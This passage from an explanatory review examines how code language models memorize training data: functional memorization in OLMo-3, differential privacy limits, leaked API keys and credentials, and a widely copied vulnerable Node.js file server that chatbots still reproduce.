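According to *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022), the allowance δ also grows, by a factor of (e^(*k*ε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1), which is about 12,800 for ten copies at ε = 1. Catal and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of training samples. Their training set of about 2.1 million tokens would have produced fewer than 10,000 samples, so δ was at least 0.0001. Multiplying that by 12,800 gives more than 1, so the formula no longer guarantees anything. Their training samples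 also overlapped, so even a line that occurred once in the dataset could be in more than one record.

This is a worst-case limit, and the actual risk may be much lower. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that general-purpose conversions from one record to several are usually loose. The results at ε = 10 also suggest that the noise protects more than the formula guarantees, since memorization fell sharply even though the formula allows a factor of 22,000 for a single record. But those results come from one extraction method, and a stronger attack might recover more.

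In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) used differential privacy throughout the training of a 1-billion-parameter model. The training data mixed web pages, code and scientific articles, and ε was at most 2 for each 1,024-token sequence. They tested about a million training passages and detected no memorization, even when they allowed small differences. However, the model performed only about as well as models from five years earlier. Catal and colleagues avoided most of this loss in performance by starting from models that could already program, but their guarantee doesn't cover those models' earlier training data.

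Repeated sequences also count as separate records under VaultGemma's guarantee. Its developers sampled some documents up to seven times, which would raise ε from 2 to 14 for a sequence that appeared in the same form each time. Copies from other sources would raise it further. To state the guarantee for a particular function, a developer would have to count every record that contains it, including records with altered copies. Neither exact deduplication nor near-deduplication of files provides that count.

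## OLMo-3 and training code repeated in different text

Most of the tests described so far look for matching text, so they would miss a model that reproduces a function's behavior in different code. For example, a pricing rule stays the same if every variable is renamed and a chain of conditions replaces a lookup table. Meeus and colleagues at Meta published their study of this functional memorization in June 2026. They mainly tested OLMo-3, a family of language models with public training data and checkpoints from different stages of training.

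### What counts as functional memorization

The researchers gave a model the first line of a training function, which states its name and inputs, and up to 250 tokens of the code before it. They left out the function's own description of what it does. They counted the function as functionally memorized if three conditions held:

1. The model's version behaved like the original on at least 80% of test inputs.
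2. Its BLEU score against the original was below 0.75, so a check for near-verbatim text would have missed it.
3. A reference model, given the same prompt, matched the original's behavior on fewer than 80% of the inputs.

The third condition is the counterfactual test, which uses an earlier checkpoint as the reference. For OLMo-3, the reference was the checkpoint from the end of general pretraining. The target was a checkpoint from after the next stage, further training on a collection called Dolmino. The test functions came from two parts of Dolmino, CraneCode (heavily rewritten Python) and Stack-Edu (public code in several languages).

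Stack-Edu was also part of pretraining, so the reference model had already trained on code from it. For functions in that code, the comparison measures only what further training added and misses any that the model had memorized earlier.

Meeus and colleagues used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to pick functions of 10 to 50 lines that reveal how a real product or service works, such as pricing formulas or fraud rules. Only 7% to 10% of the candidates qualified, and the study used up to 5,000 from each dataset. They argue for this choice because a leak of any such function would matter to its owner. Since the sample wasn't random, their rates don't apply to code in general.

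### Commission rates in three Bulgarian cities

One CraneCode function takes a city and a sales figure and returns a commission rate. It contains four rates each for Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv. Reduced to one city, the original works like this:

```python
rates = {"Varna": [(500, 0.045), (1000, 0.075),
                   (10000, 0.10), (float("inf"), 0.13)]}
for limit, rate in rates[city]:
    if sales <= limit:
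        return rate
```

Given only the function's first line, the later checkpoint of OLMo-3-32B wrote code that works like this:

```python
rates = {"Varna": (0.045, 0.075, 0.10, 0.13)}
if sales <= 500:
    return rates[city][0]
elif sales <= 1000:
    return rates[city][1]
elif sales <= 10000:
    return rates[city][2]
else:
    return rates[city][3]
```

The BLEU score was only 0.26, but the two full versions behaved the same on 80% of the test inputs. One difference is that the original reports an error for a city it doesn't list, while the model's version returns zero. The earlier checkpoint wrote flat rates for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston, and didn't match the original on any of the inputs.

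Programming skill alone wouldn't supply those rates, so this is convincing evidence of memorization. It is weaker evidence that models leak confidential logic, because the rates are public. SoftUni's *По-сложни проверки* ("More Complex Conditions"), slides for a Bulgarian programming course, contains an exercise with the same three cities, sales brackets and twelve rates. The researchers had instructed Llama to reject coursework, but it failed to reject this example. Some of the paper's other examples also look like exercises, including one that checks whether a ticket seller can give every customer the right change.

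The exercise may also explain why Dolmino contains at least three other functions with similar logic but different code, since each student would have written their own solution. A company's confidential pricing rule would probably have far fewer versions in the training data.

### Running the original and the model's versions

Functions from real projects rarely run on their own, because they depend on imports, files, web services and other parts of the program. A language model wrote the test inputs and the missing code, with one chance to correct errors, but only 12.8% of the CraneCode functions ran well enough to test.

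Meeus and colleagues therefore gave each function to a coding agent, Claude Code with the Opus 4.7 model. The agent built a working environment, with stand-ins for missing services, and wrote ten inputs that covered the function's different branches. It then ran the original and both models' versions on the same inputs. Two runs matched only if everything observable was the same, including return values, errors, printed output, changes to files and calls to outside services. The functional similarity of two versions is

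matching inputs / valid inputs

A test was valid if at least eight inputs ran successfully on the original, executed 80% of its lines and produced at least two different results. About 90% of the functions met this standard (80% in Rust). Testing took two to four minutes per function on average, depending on the language. Scores from another agent, OpenAI's Codex, correlated with these scores at 0.79, so the choice of agent probably affects which borderline functions pass.

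The execution test is so strict that it misses some obvious copying. OLMo-3-32B reproduced a function that looks up book ratings almost word for word, with a BLEU score of 0.88, but replaced an access key in the original with a variable. That change alone made the functional similarity zero. Of the functions that text matching flagged for this model, 66.9% failed the execution test. A thorough audit would need both text matching and execution tests.

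A language model can save some of this work by reading two functions and judging whether they do the same thing. The best judge found 68% of the functions that passed the execution test, while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Text matching found 26% to 29% at the same error rate. But only 89 of the 4,510 CraneCode functions with valid tests passed, so the judge would flag about 61 functions correctly and 44 wrongly. It would be useful for choosing which functions to run, but it couldn't replace the execution test.

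### Results by model and language

Across models and languages, 0.3% to 3.4% of the selected functions were functionally memorized. Near-verbatim memorization was no more common, at 0.3% to 1.0%. For OLMo-3-32B, text matching missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged, so an audit that used only text matching could miss more memorized functions than it found.

Rates ranged from 1.0% to 3.4% for OLMo-3-32B and from 0.7% to 2.8% for OLMo-3-7B, which was trained on the same data. In individual datasets, the larger model's rate was 20% to 70% higher. Two older models, StarCoder-15B and CrystalCoder-7B, had rates of 0.3% to 0.5%. Meeus and colleagues suggest that these models may have scored lower partly because they wrote fewer working functions.

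The results for OLMo-3-32B also varied by language:

| Functions | Later checkpoint reproduced the behavior | Functionally memorized |
|---|---|---|
| C | 8.1% | 3.4% |
| Rust | 8.0% | 3.4% |
| Java | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Go | 4.2% | 1.7% |
| Python (CraneCode) | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The right-hand column is lower because it leaves out both near-verbatim matches and functions that the earlier checkpoint could also reproduce. Python functions from Stack-Edu had a higher rate than those from CraneCode, possibly because the Stack-Edu functions were simpler or had more duplicates. Nobody has established why C and Rust had twice the rate of Java and Go.

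The later checkpoint was also better at programming, scoring 51.2% on HumanEval compared with 37.2% for the earlier one, so it may have been able to write some of these functions without having memorized them. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but reply that their prompts don't state what a function should do, and that faithful reproduction of meaningful logic matters even if the comparison is imperfect.

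This reply works well for arbitrary values such as the commission rates, but less well for one of the Go examples, which uses a standard method to limit how many requests a program accepts. The earlier checkpoint got the logic wrong and the later one got it right, which we would also expect if the model had become better at programming.

For C, chance differences between checkpoints seem to matter too. The later checkpoint reproduced the behavior of 8.1% of the functions, including the 3.4% that the earlier one failed to reproduce, so both reproduced at most 4.7%. But the earlier checkpoint reproduced 6.3%, so it must have succeeded on at least 1.6% of functions where the later one failed. Memorization can't explain those losses, and similar chance gains would count toward the 3.4%. The rate for C may therefore overstate what the model memorized from Dolmino, even though the method misses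 functions the model had memorized earlier.

Researchers could estimate the size of this error by running the same comparison on functions that neither checkpoint had trained on. If 1% of those functions were reproduced by the later checkpoint but not the earlier one, about one percentage point of the measured rate would come from better programming ability and chance.

### Counting duplicates with the same meaning

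Meeus and colleagues next examined whether functional memorization goes with a different kind of duplicate. They counted code as a textual duplicate of a function if the Jaccard similarity of their five-token sequences was at least 0.4. To find semantic duplicates, they used an embedding model, which converts a piece of code into a long list of numbers so that code with a similar meaning gets a similar list. The usual measure of how closely two lists *a* and *b* agree is their cosine similarity:

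cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Two lists that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. The researchers counted code as a semantic duplicate if its cosine similarity to the function was at least 0.9 and it was not already a textual duplicate.

These are the average counts for Python functions in OLMo-3-32B's Dolmino data:

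| What the later checkpoint produced | Textual duplicates | Semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Near-verbatim text | 4.76 | 54.7 |
| The same behavior in different text | 0.89 | 83.2 |
| Neither | 0.22 | 13.8 |

Functions that the model reproduced in different text had six times as many semantic duplicates as functions that it didn't reproduce. However, these groups include functions that the earlier checkpoint could also reproduce. Part of the difference could arise because common tasks have many solutions in the training data and are also easier to program without memorizing any of them.

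The two kinds of duplicate also overlap. A copy with a fifth of its tokens randomly changed falls well below a Jaccard similarity of 0.4, so it would count as a semantic duplicate if its embedding were close enough. Some of the 83 semantic duplicates may therefore be fuzzy duplicates that share most of the original's wording.

Functions with many textual duplicates often have many semantic ones as well. To separate the two, the researchers used logistic regression, which models the probability *p* that a function is in a given group:

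log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *c* + β₁*T* + β₂*S*

Here *T* and *S* are the numbers of textual and semantic duplicates, measured in standard deviations, and *c* is a constant. Each β shows how the odds change with one kind of duplicate when the number of the other stays the same. The results for Python were:

| Outcome | Textual duplicates (β₁) | Semantic duplicates (β₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Near-verbatim text | 0.68 | 0.04 |
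| The same behavior in different text | 0.06 | 0.17 |

One more standard deviation of textual duplicates roughly doubles the odds of near-verbatim reproduction (e^0.68 ≈ 2), while one more standard deviation of semantic duplicates multiplies the odds of functional reproduction by only about 1.2. The other four languages showed the same pattern, with β₁ between 0.35 and 0.86 for near-verbatim reproduction and β₂ between 0.18 and 0.35 for functional reproduction. The link between semantic duplicates and functional reproduction is therefore consistent but fairly weak.

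It is also only an association, as Meeus and colleagues say. The regression accounts for textual duplicates but not for how easy a function is to write. The *Hubble* experiments provide the best evidence that varied copies can cause this kind of memorization. In them, a model recalled planted personal details better after many paraphrases than after many exact copies. A similar experiment on code could plant different numbers of rewritten versions of a function with arbitrary values.

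### Removing duplicates by meaning

If semantic duplicates cause functional memorization, removing them should reduce it. Semantic deduplication methods such as SemDeDup compute an embedding for each document and keep only one document from any group whose embeddings are closer than a set threshold. Meeus and colleagues conclude that developers will probably need this step as well as text-based deduplication, but they didn't train a model to test it, and they leave the choice of threshold to future work.

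The case for semantic deduplication may be stronger for larger models. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared how a model's parameters would change after training on a text and after training on a translation or another altered version of it. The two changes were more alike in more capable models, so a semantic duplicate acted more like an exact copy. In weaker models, they were often no more alike than the changes from unrelated texts.

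Paraphrases added little to memorization in the small models that Shilov and colleagues tested, which suggests they might add more in large ones. Kazdan and colleagues also found that documents with very similar meanings became disproportionately common in very large collections, and in synthetic text this happened in collections about a tenth the size. But they studied web pages and didn't measure memorization.

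The main risk is deleting useful variety. A model trained on many ways of sorting a list or handling an error may learn the general method better than one trained on a single example. Meeus and colleagues note that varied examples lead models to learn more abstract knowledge, which is desirable for general facts but raises the risk of leaks when the code is confidential.

Embedding similarity is also an unreliable measure of whether two functions behave the same way. In one of the paper's examples, the earlier checkpoint generated a version of a function that builds a request to Baidu's translation service. It behaved differently from the original on every input, but the two had a cosine similarity of 0.98. The later checkpoint's version of the ticket seller's function matched the original on every input, but their similarity was only 0.66.

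With a similarity threshold of 0.9, a deduplication program would delete one of the Baidu functions and keep both ticket functions. Larger embedding models raised the ticket pair's score to about 0.9 but still scored the Baidu pair at 0.98. The duplicate counts came from the small embedding model that gave the ticket pair its lower score, so some of the code counted as semantic duplicates probably behaves differently.

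Recent experiments with related methods offer only indirect evidence about code:

- *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing repeated passages from web pages containing code raised a model's average score on five benchmarks from 38.0 to 41.4. The method appears to compare text rather than meaning, and the scores don't measure memorization.
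- For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), researchers trained classifiers to find programming tasks in training data that match benchmark problems in meaning. When the classifier for a set of Python problems flagged a match, it was right 97.7% of the time. But a quarter of its test examples were real matches. In a full training set far fewer would be, so more of its flags would be wrong. It also compares descriptions of tasks and ignores the code that solves them.
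- *ManufactuBERT* (2025) used SemDeDup on text about manufacturing. Removing more documents with a second method, D4, brought no further improvement in a short training run.

Chopra adds that embedding methods could merge versions of a file that MinHash keeps apart, but that their published uses have been on web text, not code histories. These methods also act on whole documents, so a pricing function inside two otherwise unrelated files could survive semantic deduplication, as it survives near-deduplication.

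### Suppressing memorized functions after training

Developers who find memorized functions in a finished model can also train it to stop producing them. Meeus and colleagues tried this on 275 Python functions that OLMo-3-32B had memorized, 65 of them near-verbatim and 210 functionally.

One method, negative preference optimization, lowers the probability of the memorized version without giving the model anything to write in its place. Another, direct preference optimization, also gives it an alternative. For each function, it trains the model to increase

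log(*p*(alternative) / *p*₀(alternative)) − log(*p*(memorized) / *p*₀(memorized))

where *p* is the probability under the model in training and *p*₀ is the probability before this training began. The alternatives came from the earlier checkpoint, from random samples of the later checkpoint's own output, or from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers asked Sonnet to write valid code with the same first line but different behavior. When no suitable sample or rewrite was available, they used the earlier checkpoint's version.

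The usefulness score combined a model's results on two programming benchmarks with a measure of how closely its answers to 200 other prompts matched those of the original model. The original scored 1, and the earlier checkpoint scored 0.65. Negative preference optimization could reduce memorization to about the earlier checkpoint's level, but usefulness fell to about 0.75. Alternatives from the earlier checkpoint gave a similar result, and the model's own samples did slightly better, at about 0.80. Sonnet's rewrites gave the best trade-off, reducing memorization while keeping usefulness above 0.9.

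Functional similarity fell faster than textual similarity, which may make the methods look more effective than they are. A change to one branch can make a function fail the execution test while most of the memorized logic remains. The researchers measured memorization only on the 275 functions they used for training, so the results don't show whether the model would stop reproducing functions that an audit missed. They also leave open whether further training or a determined attacker could bring the suppressed functions back.

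## Credentials that models repeat from training code

A credential is a string that gives access to an account or service, such as a password, an API key (which identifies a program to an online service) or the private key that controls a cryptocurrency wallet. Programmers sometimes publish source code that contains credentials. Most keys are random, so if a model outputs a key that appears in its training code, that is strong evidence of memorization unless the key was in the prompt. A test key for the payment company Stripe, for example, has a fixed prefix followed by 24 letters and digits, which allows about 10⁴³ combinations.

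Random strings are also hard to memorize, because the surrounding text doesn't help predict their characters. The fine-tuned StarCoder2 models seldom completed passages that occurred only once, and most of those passages were probably more predictable than a key. A key that belongs to one programmer should occur once, so if models repeat keys fairly often, many of those keys probably have more copies than their owners realize.

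### How one key ends up in many files

Forking a repository copies any keys in it. If the owner later deletes a key, it remains in earlier commits and in forks made before the deletion. Programmers also copy configuration files between projects without replacing every value, and readers of a tutorial may paste its sample code, including the key, into their own projects.

Test fixtures, the fixed data that a program's tests rely on, spread in the same way. Programmers have little reason to change a key in a fixture, because the test may fail if they do.

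A key often stays the same while the file containing it changes, so counting identical files can greatly understate the number of copies of the key.

### The private key in a Bitcoin test

Yang and colleagues scanned CodeParrot's 20,000 unprompted outputs for sensitive data. They found 25 keys, 25 IP addresses and 914 email addresses that exactly matched the training data, even though CodeParrot's developers had removed identical files. They show one output that contains a private key, with the value masked, and warn that the key might expose financial accounts.

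The key probably came from a test file by Bitcoin Core (2016), the project that maintains the main Bitcoin software. The model's output places the key in a class called `SignMessagesTest`, which uses Bitcoin's test framework, and the Bitcoin Core file contains the same class with the key unmasked. The test signs a message and compares the result with an expected signature, so it needs a key that never changes. Yang and colleagues masked the key in their paper, so readers cannot compare the two values directly, but the names and the order of the lines match.

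The key is therefore almost certainly a public test value. It uses Bitcoin's format for test networks, where coins have no monetary value. Someone could convert it for use on the real network, but their wallet's private key would already have been public for years. The output is good evidence that CodeParrot memorized a random string, but not that it exposed anyone's money.

Bitcoin's many forks help explain how such a key could have enough copies for a model to memorize it. Developers of other cryptocurrencies started from copies of Bitcoin's code, including its tests. One fork, Bitcoin ABC, also copied later changes to this test. In *Improve signmessages functional test*, Fabien (2019) brought over a change that mess110 (2017) had made to Bitcoin's version under the same title. Fabien told reviewers that the expected signature differed because Bitcoin ABC's signing algorithm used different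 data. The two projects' files therefore have different hashes, although they test the same function.

The test has spread further since then. A Rust package bundles Bitcoin ABC's copy, and a server outside GitHub hosts a mirror of Bitcoin Core's repository. In 2021, Bitcoin Core split the test and moved the part that signs with a private key into a new file, so projects that copied the code before the split have different files from those that copied it afterward. Exact deduplication would keep one copy of each variant, but nobody has published a count of the variants in CodeParrot's training data. Repetition is a likely but unproven explanation for this output.

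In another, more worrying example from Yang and colleagues, CodeParrot produced a username, a password and a public IP address for a network device, all memorized from its training data. If the credentials still worked, anyone who received that output could have logged in to the device.

### Real keys, invented keys and placeholders

A real key gives access to someone's account, or did before the owner canceled it. Models also invent keys that have the right length and characters but have never belonged to anyone, and they repeat memorized placeholders from documentation, which either don't work or open only a public test account. A program that checks only the format can count all three as leaks.

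*Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023) tested six code completion tools with 900 prompts based on GitHub files that contained credentials. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, produced 2,702 keys in the right format, but only 200 of them (7%) also appeared on GitHub. The researchers tried only keys that weren't sensitive and found two that worked, both examples from Stripe's documentation. Some of the keys they didn't try may also have worked.

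In *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested StarCoder2 and four other open models on six kinds of key, using 200 code files for each kind. They counted a key as real if it still worked, or if it appeared on GitHub and wasn't just a usage example. Of the 6,000 outputs, 2,684 had the right format and 1,076 were real. CodeLlama-13B produced the most real keys, 358, and StableCode-3B the fewest, 95. These figures don't give the number of people affected, because a key that all five models memorized counts at least five times in the total.

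Nie and colleagues also found that StarCoder2 assigned different probabilities to real and invented keys. For real keys, the model usually had low confidence in the first few tokens, but its probabilities were above 0.9 by the tenth token. For invented keys, the probabilities stayed scattered between 0 and 0.9. This may be because the first characters determine which memorized key the model is writing, and it then reproduces the rest from memory.

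### Codex and newer general models

Niu, Mirza and colleagues (2023), in *CodexLeaks*, looked for personal data of all kinds in the output of Codex, the OpenAI model then behind Copilot. They collected five responses to each of 512 prompts. An automated filter discarded responses that seemed unlikely to be memorized, and a GitHub search narrowed the rest to 124, which the researchers read. They confirmed 43 leaks, or 16.8 per 1,000 responses collected.

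Only four of the leaks were secrets: two passwords, a private key and an item of biometric data. That is 6.4 per 1,000 responses to prompts about secrets, compared with 28.2 for identifying details such as addresses. Niu and colleagues attribute the lower rate to GitHub's secret scanning, which warns owners about exposed credentials. This is plausible, but four cases are too few to establish the cause.

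Dates of birth made up 15 of the 43 leaks, and 14 of those belonged to someone other than the person in the prompt. An 80-year period contains only about 29,000 dates, so a model could easily produce one by chance that belongs to somebody on GitHub. A match for a long random key is much stronger evidence of memorization.

In the most recent of these studies, *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (May 2026), Ge, Chen and colleagues asked three models from OpenAI and two from DeepSeek to write software tests whose inputs called for personal data. The models refused about a third of the requests. After a GitHub search and human review, the researchers report an average of 92.6 confirmed leaks per 6,000 test cases, or about 15 per 1,000. That average weights the two companies equally, and it rises to about 95 per 6,000 if each of the five models counts equally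 instead.

For secret keys, the OpenAI models averaged 181 plausible values per 400 test cases. Fewer than ten of these passed the GitHub search, and reviewers confirmed eight. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to the models programmers use in late 2026.

The method may also inflate the count. To get realistic values, Ge and colleagues included example fragments in their prompts, some of which came from leaks they had confirmed in earlier runs. A model could copy such a fragment from the prompt instead of recalling it from training.

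The table compares the results for credentials:

| Model | Right format | Confirmed | What counted as confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeParrot | Not reported | 25 keys | Exact match in the training data |
| Codex | Not reported | 4 secrets | 1 to 100 matches on GitHub, then human review |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,702 | 200 keys | Match on GitHub |
| Five open code models | 2,684 | 1,076 keys | Working, or on GitHub and not just an example |
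| Three OpenAI models | 181 per model | 8 keys per model | 1 to 100 matches on GitHub, then human review |

These numbers can't be used to rank the models by risk because the studies prompted the models differently. Nie and colleagues gave the models code that came just before a key in a public file, while both Niu and colleagues and Ge and colleagues mostly used invented situations. The first approach shows what a model has stored, and the second is closer to showing what an outsider could obtain without already having the file.

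### Copies that the studies didn't count

None of these studies reports how often each key occurred in the training data. Outside researchers couldn't have counted the keys for Codex, Copilot and the models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, because the data isn't public. Yang and colleagues counted copies of the code fragments that CodeParrot memorized, but didn't give separate figures for keys.

Niu et al. and Ge et al. used the number of GitHub matches only as a filter. They discarded strings with more than 100 matches, reasoning that a private detail is unlikely to appear in so many places. This saves reviewers from reading thousands of placeholders, but it removes the strings that would best show the effect of repetition. The filter would probably have removed the Bitcoin test key, as well as a working password that 200 projects had copied.

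Nie and colleagues' results offer some indirect evidence. Their search found 15,123 files with Google API keys and only 569 with Stripe test keys, yet the models produced more real Stripe test keys than any other kind. The researchers suggest that Stripe's keys are easier to memorize because they are short and have a simple pattern. But Alibaba Cloud's key IDs are even shorter, and the models produced few real ones.

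Another possible explanation is that the number of copies of each key matters more than the number of files with that kind of key. Most of the 15,123 Google files may contain a key that occurs nowhere else, while many of the 569 Stripe files may repeat the same few keys from documentation and tutorials. The two Stripe examples in *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* fit this explanation, but testing it would require counting the copies of each key.

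Placeholder keys provide more evidence that repetition drives memorization. Companies publish them for everyone to copy, so if repetition matters, models should be especially likely to repeat them. Nie and colleagues tested eight other kinds of key, of which Amazon's cloud access keys were the most common on GitHub. The models produced few real Amazon keys, and the researchers think this is because the models had mostly memorized Amazon's widely shared example. DeepSeek-Coder had similarly memorized a sample key for Tencent Cloud that contains the word "EXAMPLE".

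### A live key with 57,029 appearances

But many copies don't prove that a key is harmless. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, describes a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many model developers use. Leon's employer, Truffle Security, ran its scanner for secrets on the December 2024 archive of 2.67 billion pages. It counted a credential as live only if the service accepted it.

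The scanner found 11,908 live credentials on 2.76 million pages, an average of at least 230 pages per credential. It found 63% of them on more than one page. One key for WalkScore, a service that rates how walkable neighborhoods are, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains.

Some of this repetition occurs because web developers reuse keys. Leon found that some software firms put the same key on several clients' sites. A WalkScore key that already appears on thousands of public pages may not give access to much. But the scan also found nearly 1,500 different keys for the email marketing service Mailchimp. Attackers could use these keys to steal data or send fraudulent messages.

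As a vendor, Truffle Security has a commercial interest in the problem. Its count is more credible than a search for strings in the right format because each service checked the keys, but the company didn't test whether any model would repeat one. The title also goes further than the evidence. Leon had no access to DeepSeek's own training data, and the archive was released in the same month as DeepSeek's V3 model, too late to have been used in training it. Earlier crawls probably contained many of the same keys, but developers filter and deduplicate crawls before using them.

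### Removing copies, removing the key and revoking it

Suppose a key appears in 100 files. Sixty are identical, thirty are slightly different versions of the same file, and ten are unrelated files into which programmers have pasted the key. Each method would have a different effect:

| Method | Files that still contain the key | Does the key still work? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | Yes |
| Exact deduplication | 41 | Yes |
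| Near-deduplication | 11 | Yes |
| Redaction that recognizes the key | 0 | Yes |
| Revocation by the owner | 100 | No |

Suppose a key appears in 100 files, of which 60 are identical, 30 are near-copies of those, and 10 are unrelated. Exact deduplication keeps one of the identical files and the other 40, so the key remains in 41 files. Near-deduplication leaves it in 11 if it groups the identical files and near-copies into one cluster. Both methods make the key rarer, but neither removes it. For the WalkScore key, keeping one page per subdomain would remove 97% of the copies and leave 1,871.

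Splitting the Bitcoin test would cause a similar problem. If the new file contained half of the old one and little else, their Jaccard similarity would be about 0.5. Near-deduplication with a threshold of 0.7 would keep both files, so the same key could remain in the training data twice.

Redaction removes the credential and leaves the surrounding code. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, describes the usual procedure. Developers label the sensitive strings in a sample of code, train a detector on the sample, then run it over the whole dataset and mask what it finds. Redaction works on every file that contains a recognizable key, even if the files are very different.

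The main weakness of redaction is that it only removes secrets that a detector recognizes. A Stripe key has a distinctive prefix, but a password may be an ordinary word. A detector that misses a password in one file may miss it in every other file too, whereas deduplication would at least have reduced the number of copies. Niu and colleagues also warn that detectors flag harmless strings and that their accuracy varies by programming language. Developers therefore have good reason to use both redaction and deduplication. Once a detector finds a key in one file, they can search all the other files for the same string to catch copies that the detector missed.

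Revoking a key means canceling it with the service that issued it. It doesn't reduce memorization, and a model may keep producing the key for years, but the key no longer opens anything. Unlike redacting a training set, revocation also works for models that have already finished training and for copies that remain on GitHub. Leon reports that Truffle Security worked with the most affected services to revoke or replace several thousand of the keys it found. A cryptocurrency key has no issuer to cancel it, so its owner has to move the money to a new wallet before someone else takes it.

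Nobody can revoke a date of birth or a home address. The owners of the 914 email addresses in CodeParrot's output could change them, but that would be inconvenient and wouldn't hide who had written the code. Redaction before training therefore matters more for personal data than for keys. If a model has already memorized the data, its developers can filter the output or try to train the model to forget it, as *Scrub It Out!* (2025) does for code models. An output filter works only on the developer's own service, since anyone who has downloaded the model can run it without the filter.

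## A vulnerable Node.js file server copied across GitHub

When a vulnerable function has been copied into many projects, each project's maintainers have to fix their own copy, whereas the owner of a leaked key can make every copy useless at once by revoking it. Any copy of the function left unfixed can end up in training data. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025) traced one vulnerable snippet from a 2010 post into public projects, then tested whether chatbots write code with the same flaw.

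### How the server gives away private files

The code is a small web server for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. It is supposed to serve the files in one folder, such as web pages and images. A minimal version looks like this:

```js
http.createServer((req, res) => {
  const requested = url.parse(req.url).pathname;
  const file = path.join(process.cwd(), requested);
  res.end(fs.readFileSync(file));
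}).listen(8080);
```

Suppose the server runs in the folder `/home/myapp`. If a visitor requests `/logo.png`, the server joins the two paths and sends `/home/myapp/logo.png`. Two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so a request for `/../../etc/passwd` leads to `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists the computer's user accounts. The server never checks that the joined path is still inside its own folder, so it sends that file too. Security researchers call this a path traversal vulnerability.

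An attacker can use the same trick to read the server's environment variables, where programmers often keep passwords and keys. Some versions also crash if an attacker requests a file that never ends, because they try to load all of it into memory before sending anything.

Akhoundali and colleagues used GPT-4 to write patches that reject any request containing two dots in a row. Most added only five lines.

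### From a Gist to 1,756 projects

The oldest copy found was posted in 2010 on Gist, GitHub's snippet-sharing service. It has 543 stars and 204 forks, which is unusual for a Gist. By 2015 the same code was in a document written by Mozilla's developer community, which didn't fix it until 2022. The vulnerable version had meanwhile reached Stack Overflow, where it remained through several edits. One Stack Overflow page with the code has had more than 758,000 views. Several Node.js courses also taught it.

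To find copies in public projects, the researchers searched GitHub for files that used the relevant Node.js functions. They ran a static analysis tool on these files, which looks for flaws without running the code, and then tried to start each suspicious server and attack it. They placed a file with random contents outside the server's folder, and confirmed the path traversal flaw only if the server returned that file.

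| Stage | Files remaining |
|---|---|
| Matched the search | 41,870 |
| Flagged by static analysis | 8,397 |
| Started automatically | 4,489 |
| Attacked successfully | 1,756 |

The paper usually describes the last figure as 1,756 projects. The number of projects may be slightly lower, since 36 repositories had two vulnerable files each. But the total on GitHub is almost certainly higher. GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query, and the researchers could only partly work around that limit. When they started 30 popular projects by hand after the automatic method had failed, 9 were vulnerable. They also didn't test forks, and the most popular vulnerable project had over 5,200 of them.

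Few of the projects have been repaired. The researchers sent full reports to 464 projects, and 63 fixed the flaw. The researchers generated around 1,600 working patches, but Universiteit Leiden's *Vulnerability in open-source code has been floating around for 15 years* (2025) mistakenly states that this many projects have already been patched. Most of the unpopular or abandoned projects weren't notified, and a model developer may still collect their code.

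### Why developers thought the code was safe

A commenter on the original Gist pointed out in 2012 that the code was vulnerable, and another developer raised the same concern in 2014. A third then tested the code and said it was safe. The argument started again in 2018, and again a developer insisted that the code was fine.

Akhoundali and colleagues think these developers' tools misled them. Web browsers and curl, a common command-line program for making web requests, simplify an address before sending it. If a tester enters `/../../etc/passwd`, either one removes the dots and requests `/etc/passwd`. The server looks for that path inside its own folder, finds nothing and returns an error, so the attack seems to have failed. A curl user has to add the option `--path-as-is` to send the dots unchanged.

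An attacker can easily write a program that leaves the dots in place. All but seven of the 1,756 successful attacks used the simplest kind of request, with the dots undisguised. A working example of the attack would probably have settled the argument on the Gist, but nobody posted one. Any model trained on such a discussion would have been trained on both the warnings and the assurances that the code was safe.

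### What chatbots wrote when asked for a file server

The researchers next asked several chatbots to write a file server without third-party libraries. In one set of conversations they asked for a secure server from the start, and in another they asked the chatbot to secure its code only after it had written a first version. They tested the code in every answer by attacking it, so the results don't depend on whether the code looked like the original snippet.

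| Request | Vulnerable answers |
|---|---|
| Write a file server | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Follow-up: make it secure | 42 of 80 (53%) |
| Write a secure file server | 56 of 80 (70%) |

After the follow-up request, some of the chatbots fixed the flaw in at least 34 of the 76 vulnerable servers. Asking for security at the start worked less well. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) cites a similar finding about ChatGPT, which could recognize vulnerabilities in code but kept writing them.

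These percentages depend heavily on the choice of chatbots, since each gave only ten answers to each request. GPT-3.5 and Copilot's "balanced" mode never produced a secure server, while Copilot's "precise" mode did best after the follow-up. The ban on third-party libraries also matters, because a programmer who uses a well-maintained file-serving library doesn't have to write the missing check.

*New Study Uncovers Vulnerable Code Pattern Exposes GitHub Projects To Path Traversal*, a Cyber Security News article, lists GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Copilot, Claude and Gemini among the systems tested, but doesn't give versions for the last three. The paper appeared in May 2025, so all the models are now at least a year and a half old, and GPT-3.5 dates from 2022.

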